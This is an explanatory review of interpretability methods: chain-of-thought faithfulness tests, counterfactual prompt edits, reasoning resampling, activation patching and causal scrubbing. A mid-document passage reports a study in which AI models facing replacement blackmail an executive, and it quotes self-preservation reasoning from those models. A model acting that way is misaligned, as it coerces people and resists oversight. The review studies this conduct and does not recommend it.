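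Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models with three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the responses that switched failed it. But they argue that an explanation that leaves out a cause is incomplete, and can still describe reasoning that influenced the answer. When they replaced the reasoning that had failed the test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the reasoning affected the answer, although this doesn't show that it described the model's process accurately.

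Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more responses per question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 0.9 chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 0.5. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or formatting. They take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions a hint in one response out of ten would have a 0.81 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and most users read only one response.

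The larger problem is that hint tests are narrow, because the tester knows the cause in advance and looks for one effect. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

### Finding causes in real conversations

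Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to explain behaviour that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question that can identify the behaviour in a single response.
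3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It repeats this with about 10 to 15 different edits, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question each time.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30.

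The agent's other edits helped narrow down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename the parameters `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |
| Rename the parameters `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |

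The error survived without the surrounding program, so the program did not cause it. It also occurred more often with `upper` and `lower` than with neutral names, which suggests that Gemma was responding to the meaning of the names rather than only to the words "max" and "min". The evidence is weaker on whether Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful. The agent listed this idea as refuted, although asking for bugs halved the error rate.

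For reasons like this, Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, rather than the agent's explanations. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. The wide gap makes it less likely that a claim is mislabelled by chance. With 30 responses each with and without the edit, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points.

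### Predicting an edit's effect without running it

These claims made it possible to test whether looking inside a model helps to predict its behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true, using either the text alone or up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into entries from a learned dictionary.

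The table shows the results for Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Agent | Text only | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

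None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues let the agents only read activations, not change them or the prompt, because changing either would have meant running the experiment, or something close to it, rather than predicting its result. The finding is therefore not evidence for or against methods such as activation patching. The highest possible score is also unclear, since some effects may be impossible to predict without rerunning the model.

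Anyone who can run the model could try the edit directly, so the test is a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists, such as finding out whether an unstated suspicion of being tested influenced a model. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves easily spotted concepts in the activations that don't appear in the prompt, whereas something in the prompt usually causes natural behaviour.

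They also tested whether models can predict how edits will change their own behaviour. Training on CHIVE's results improved these predictions considerably. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two, both models predicted that one's behaviour equally well. They found no sign that a model had useful private information about the causes of its own behaviour.

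Written explanations did no better. The untrained models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because their specific, confident claims about effects were often wrong.

### Edits that change too much

A counterfactual edit can mislead by changing several things at once. If a tester rewrites a paragraph to remove one fact and also makes it shorter and more formal, any of these changes could explain a new answer. The model's behaviour can also be so unstable that almost any edit changes it. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. The edit did cause the change, but it would be a poor explanation to say that the model chose Sarah because of the original wording.

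CHIVE has three filters for such cases. A judge model removes claims with a vague mechanism, such as a combination of story elements that happens to produce a certain name. Another agent receives only a description of the edit's purpose, writes its own version of the edit, and checks whether the effect occurs again. This removes effects that depend on exact wording. A judge also removes claims whose edit changed more than one factor. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the number of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 to 1,294. The tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered claims either.

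Even a clean edit may not show whether a stated reason contributed to the model's choice. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Moving the show did not make it less popular, so popularity was not enough to explain the choice. Popularity may still have contributed, and a tester could check this by putting an obscure show first.

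### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

A tester can also edit the chain of thought. If the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, changes to the reasoning should affect the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 samples of reasoning per question.

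The first test cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In the second, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model originally calculated, correctly, that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

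Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
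| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. For logic, the reasoning influenced its answers without improving them. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the largest model, perhaps because the largest model could answer more questions without reasoning.

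Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the reasoning encoded hidden information. Another model, which had not seen the question, paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact wording did not seem to matter much. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, which suggests that the benefit did not come just from processing more text.

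Later results make the paraphrasing test harder to interpret. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of reasoning in many languages, found that paraphrasing changed the answer in 16% of cases, while adding a mistake changed it in only 8%. If the tests measured how much models rely on the meaning of their reasoning, adding a mistake should have had more effect than paraphrasing. The paper concludes that these edits clearly measure only how much the answer depends on the specific text.

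*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer from whether the reasoning constrains it when the reasoning is wrong. A model might be able to solve a problem without any reasoning and still follow a mistake that someone has inserted. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that editing the reasoning strongly influenced a robot controller that writes out its reasoning before acting. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, naming the wrong object in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

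A test is more informative if the explanation predicts a particular new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of two to six made-up facts to look up, using invented words so that the models could not already know the answers. For each step, they worked out which final answer should follow if the step had a different result. Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of cases when they changed the step in the text, and in 76.9% when they left the text alone and replaced the activations at the same words.

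Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, because the model may be rereading a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent. However, replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt, which should have been enough to change the answer, worked in only 83% of cases. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the limits of the activation method. They also found that Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps than the larger Qwen3-4B, with 54.8% of activation replacements producing the predicted answer. The earlier pattern of larger models relying less on reasoning therefore does not hold everywhere.

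### Text the model would not have written

Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning may cause a distribution shift, even if the sentence is good English. The model normally continues text it has just written, and the inserted sentence may be one it would almost never write at that point. Its response may therefore differ from its response to its own reasoning. Rows of dots are a more extreme case. Long rows slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, and Lanham and colleagues suggest this may be because the dots were unfamiliar to the model.

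Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent models were only slightly able to tell when someone had changed their reasoning, and had trouble identifying the change. Deliberate suspicion is therefore a less likely explanation for most results, but an edit the model doesn't notice can still lead it to reason in an unusual way.

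Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call a replacement "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and "off-policy" otherwise. To get an on-policy replacement, they sample many continuations from the model at the same point and choose one with the meaning they want.

They compared the two in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. On average, sentences that were handwritten or taken from another model or another run had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

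Handwritten and on-policy sentences differed less in their effect on the text that immediately followed. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on that text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for on-policy ones. The model changed its plan in 64.7% of cases with handwritten sentences and 67.4% with on-policy ones.

Part of the on-policy sentences' advantage may come from what they say. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one on-policy sentence was "However, that's speculative", which responded to a particular idea in the preceding text. A specific objection may have more effect than a vague one even if both are equally natural. On mathematics problems, on-policy sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases and handwritten ones in only 9.2%, so off-policy edits do not always understate the influence of reasoning.

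### Resampling the reasoning

A tester can also measure a sentence's importance by resampling, which uses only text the model wrote. The tester cuts the reasoning off just before the sentence and has the model finish it many times, then does the same with the sentence left in.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, express the result as the step's advantage:

advantage = P(original answer | reasoning so far + this step) − P(original answer | reasoning so far)

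In one solution to a geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The first check did not change the probability of its final answer. In the second, the model found a sign error, which raised that probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Each probability is an estimate from 50 continuations.

In mathematics solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its extended reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying these steps, so it is hard to tell from a step's text how much it mattered.

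Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly. Whenever a similar sentence appears, they have the model continue again from that point, and they count the attempts needed until the idea no longer appears. They compare the original outcomes with those of runs where the idea never reappears. For the blackmail scenario, they used four models, with 20 chains of thought per model and 100 continuations per sentence.

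Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took about one to four attempts to remove. Removing them hardly changed the outcome probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 (0 means identical). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more.

The method partly guarantees the result for planning, because a run in which the model never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is very likely to be one in which it doesn't threaten him. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem. It is good evidence that the stated reason did not drive the decision, but a preference for survival may still have influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues also say their finding is not definitive, because they observed only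 the model's text.

### When the answer survives an edit

An unchanged answer is often harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may have reached the answer before it wrote the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues suspected for easy science questions. Or it may have corrected an inserted error or found the missing information in another sentence. Letting the model continue writing after the edit shows whether it writes a correction, while making it answer immediately prevents it from writing one.

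A step can also be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. If a tester removes a step that calculates part of the expression and resamples, the model writes an equivalent step and reaches the same answer. Replacing the step with a wrong value, however, may change the answer. Resampling measures whether the sentence made the answer more likely than whatever the model would have written instead, while inserting an error tests whether the answer follows from the sentence's content.

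The same distinction matters for one of their broader findings. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that many of these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations included the rest of the reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably reached the answer when it could reason. It might have failed without reasoning.

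How important a reasoning step appears can depend on what the tester holds fixed, as experiments with planted hints show. When Du and colleagues added a hint about who was in the wrong to descriptions of personal conflicts, the share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. In a typical example, the model was almost certain to give the hinted answer from the start, so no sentence in its reasoning seemed to matter.

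Macar and colleagues removed the hint instead. They selected 40 questions on which a hint had changed a model's answers. For each question, they took a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning of it into a prompt with no hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint.

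These results are compatible. While the hint is still in the prompt, it can push every new continuation towards the same answer, so changing the reasoning makes little difference. Once the hint is removed, the model keeps giving that answer only if the reasoning carries the hint's influence. The hint and the reasoning can each be enough to produce the answer, like the two inputs of the "either" function, so a test that removes only one of them may miss that one's effect.

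In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep the response fixed and change only the prompt. They compare the model's next-word probabilities with and without a suggestion that the author of a story was in the wrong, at every position in the response. This can reveal an influence that never appears in the text. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but they found only 113 of 500 responses that acknowledged it. A Gemma model's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and they found 4 such responses. The suggestion also changed the probabilities of words that frame the story, such as "dismissed" or "unfairly" in descriptions of how the author was treated. Im and colleagues then replaced the model's activations to find where it stored this influence.

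## Swapping activations between two runs

Editing a prompt can show that a fact in it affects the answer, but not which parts of the model are responsible for the effect. Activation patching tests explanations about those parts by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Mueller and colleagues trace its popularity to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, which scored parts of language models by their causal effect.

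### Three runs

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on a normal prompt and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on an altered prompt that should have a different answer.
3. **Patched run.** Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. If the model answers "Paris" in the patched run, the copied activation was enough to bring back the original answer. This doesn't mean that the component worked alone, because its activation may contain the results of many earlier steps.

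Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests necessity instead. The same choice applies to a circuit, a set of components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out four possible tests:

| Prompt | What the tester replaces | Expected result if the circuit is right |
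|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The answer disappears |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted activations | The answer stays |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The answer returns |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | The answer does not return |

The two middle rows both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but the test on the clean prompt is stricter. When the tester puts clean activations into a corrupted run, information from them can still spread through connections outside the circuit. The test on the clean prompt prevents this by replacing everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations.

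### A circuit of 26 heads

The best-known case is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

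The logit difference is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A head that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change this difference. Measuring probability instead can miss heads that matter. Zhang and Nanda found that the right name's probability in their corrupted runs averaged only 0.03, so patches could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Because of this, they missed one of the two heads that work against the right answer when they measured probability, but they found both with the logit difference.

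Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads use this to steer the name mover heads away from "John", and the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes several other groups of heads, for a total of 26, each at particular positions in the text. These make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

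To test the circuit, researchers ran it on the real sentence and replaced the activations of all other heads with averages. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The test left the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, intact. Disabling all MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit's 26 heads do not fully explain how the model does it.

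### The faithfulness score

Researchers now often use a score that also takes the corrupted run into account, as Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) do in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 1 means the patched run fully recovers the clean result, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. If the clean result is 3, the corrupted result −1 and the patched result 2, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. If the corrupted result were 1, the same patched result would give 1/2, or 50%. The 87% for GPT-2 leaves out the corrupted result, which is the same as setting it to 0. In this example, that would give 2/3, or 67%.

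The score can also be negative or exceed 100%. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. A score of 120% is therefore further from the model's behaviour than one of 95%.

These details affect which explanation researchers end up with. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, a study of models that take both speech and text, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) chose the smallest circuits that scored above 0.8, which contained 20% of the components in one model and 10% in another. A different corrupted prompt could change the scores, and therefore the size of the circuit that passes.

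### What replaces the activation

Setting an activation to zero to remove it may give that component an unusual value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components might rely on the activation's average value. They got noisy results with zeros and used averages instead.

Averaging activations over a set of prompts removes what varies among the prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure as the originals but with three different names. These averages preserved the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name was right. Averaging over the original sentences would also have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute.

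Another option is to replace an activation with one from a single other prompt. This replaces the original information with different information, which can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues show the difference with a task in which a model picks an athlete's sport from three options. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used activations from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%.

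In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all these replacements on one scale. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, with one true and the other false. For a given neuron, a dose of 1 is its activation on the original statement, −1 is its activation on the opposite one, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the original, true statement and 2 on the false one, the halfway point is 3, so setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −3. This pushes the neuron three times as far below the halfway point as the false statement does, instead of removing the signal for "true".

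Using an average can cause the same problem for individual pairs. If a neuron's two activations are nearly equal, even a small departure from the halfway point is a large dose. With zeros, averages and random samples, the data determine the dose, which varies from pair to pair.

### Noise and matched prompts

Testers can also corrupt the prompt. One method adds random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. Another replaces a key word to produce a matched prompt, an ordinary sentence with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 small by changing the second "John" in each sentence.

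In clean runs, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads did the same with the two names reversed. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had disrupted how the heads worked as well as removing information.

This disruption can make a correct explanation look wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, the inhibition heads largely determine what the name movers do, so restoring them should restore the answer. Doing so gave a normalised score of 1.04 with matched prompts, but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but it suggests that the low score came from an unfamiliar internal state rather than a mistake in the explanation. They recommend matched prompts whenever possible.

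The choice between noise and matched prompts also affects where in the model a behaviour seems to take place. In a larger version of GPT-2, patching with noise suggested that the middle layers were especially important for recalling facts, with a peak two to five times as high as with matched prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

Even with matched prompts, the tester must decide which word to change. Replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. Replacing the two names at their first appearance revealed all three with almost every method. The first edit changes which name is repeated, while the second changes the names that the name movers copy. A head may look unimportant only because it handles information that is the same in both prompts.

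A patched run can also combine activations from the two prompts in a way that never occurs in normal use, even if the prompts are matched and both are ordinary sentences.

### How far the circuit's score moves

Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the 26-head circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, its score rose substantially, to a median well over 100% at the positions the circuit specifies. Using single samples instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every position in the text. Averaging over more prompts raised it.

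The circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. On the real data, the second gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual sentences.

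Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. If the tester replaces activations with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but if the tester uses averages from similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose the right name. Two circuits can therefore differ without either being wrong. A score means little unless the tester says which task it measures.

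In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a more serious gap when they checked whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The table shows how often the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness score | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
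|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Sample from another prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned value | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

The learned values are constants chosen to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's. With averages instead, the circuit scored almost perfectly, but it usually gave the right name when the model gave the wrong one. The circuit is therefore a good account of how a model could do this task, but it doesn't explain GPT-2's errors well.

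Zhang and colleagues then added heads at 63 more combinations of head and position. On a new set of sentences, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached a median of 29%, so a larger circuit alone doesn't explain most of the improvement. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm doesn't use. Replacing that information with information about a snack restored the right name for 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes.

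The size of a circuit also depends on the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small to find the smallest set that can transfer an answer from one prompt to another. Three heads were enough. This does not contradict the 26-head circuit, because the three heads' activations came from a complete run of the model on the other prompt, which included the other heads' computation.

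He and colleagues ran the same test on five models with the same design as GPT-2 small, which differed from each other only in their random training seed. Two heads were enough in each. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, so a circuit found in one model may not describe another that behaves almost identically.

### Components that take over

The 26-head circuit includes backup components, which can hide the importance of the heads they stand in for. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over much of the copying, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers.

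Path patching can prevent this compensation by changing what a component sends to chosen destinations and leaving everything else it sends unchanged. Wang and colleagues used it to change only the part of each head's signal that reached the output without passing through other heads. Later heads still received the head's normal signal, so they did not compensate, and the name movers' contribution became visible.

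They also tested whether the circuit was complete by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by about the same amount. If the model has a parallel route that the circuit leaves out, the model will keep working when the circuit fails. Their performance stayed close when the researchers disabled random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning. The gap shows that the circuit is missing something, but not how the circuit usually behaves, because the search targeted extreme cases.

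Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account, in which the apparent backup components were active all along. They describe a component's contribution to the right answer as a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

A component's contribution is own + γ × dose, where the dose is the strength of the signal in an earlier neuron, "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on that signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to it. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the contribution is −1 in a normal run, where the dose is 1, so the component works against the right answer. The contribution is +1 at a dose of 0 and +3 at a dose of −1. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, though it would seem to have started compensating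 for the missing signal if we compared only the normal run with the run at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

To distinguish this from a backup that switches on, the researchers varied the dose in steps. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A switch would have left the contribution flat until the signal had fallen far enough, then raised it. Across four models, 68 of the 81 components they could test responded clearly to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

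The evidence for a smooth response is good within this range, but testing only a few doses cannot rule out a slightly curved one. The main experiments also covered only true-or-false judgments, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 remain unexplained.

On either account, disabling a component measures two things at once: the loss of its contribution and the response of everything after it.

### Estimating the effect without rerunning

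Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation gives an accurate estimate of patching's effect if the output changes at a steady rate as the activation changes. If the output is instead the square of the activation, and patching raises the activation from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. But the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the real effect.

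Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this error came from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the component itself. A correction based only on the component's own curve made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. Their method instead adds a term for how the gradient changes as the patch passes through the whole network. In the example above, this term is 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 8. For large changes, the method divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one.

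The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
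| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction worked well for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama but helped little with factual recall. In Pythia, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

These errors can remove real components from a circuit. When Zhang and Wang actually patched one duplicate token head in GPT-2 small, it had the seventh-largest effect of any head. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

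A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate is inaccurate. The ratio is 4/4, or 1, in the squared example, and it was 1.32 for the misranked head. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. A tester can therefore use the estimate to screen every component and rerun the model for the doubtful ones.

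Circuits built from gradient estimates still need to be tested separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used one such method to select 5% of the connections in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task. A circuit found on sentences with the names in one order scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the other order. These low scores could come from poor estimates or from keeping too few connections.

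Zhang and Wang measured accuracy against activation patching, so even a perfect estimate would only match the result of a rerun. In their factual recall tests, they corrupted the prompt by replacing one token with a random one, so that result would describe how the model responds to a prompt it would rarely see.

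## Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues gave each group of heads in their 26-head circuit a role, such as detecting the repeated name. Their faithfulness score came from replacing activations outside the circuit, so a head could do something quite different from its proposed role without changing the score. Causal scrubbing tests the proposed roles by also replacing activations inside the circuit, in every way that those roles allow. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022.

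### What a hypothesis must supply

A hypothesis includes a graph of the model, in which nodes are computations and arrows show where each result is used. It also includes a simpler graph of the computations that supposedly explain the behaviour, and a map from each node of the simpler graph to a part of the model. Every arrow in the simpler graph must also exist in the model. Under the hypothesis, any part of the model that the map leaves out is unimportant for the behaviour.

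Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two exceeds 3. Someone proposes that part A of the model checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two answers. They also propose that part C and the third number don't affect the output.

The map implies that A's activations are interchangeable between any two inputs for which A should have the same answer, though it doesn't specify how A stores that answer. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so copying A's activation from one run into the other should not affect the output.

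Researchers can redraw the model's graph as long as its output stays the same on all the data. For example, they can split a head's output into a value predicted by a formula and an error term, then propose that only the predicted value matters.

### The recursive algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It works backwards from the output:

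1. Choose a random reference input from the dataset.
2. For each important part that feeds into the output, choose another random input that agrees with the reference on the feature proposed for that part.
3. Rebuild that part's activation by repeating step 2 for the parts that feed into it, with the newly chosen input as the reference.
4. For the unimportant parts that feed into a node, use their activations from one random input.
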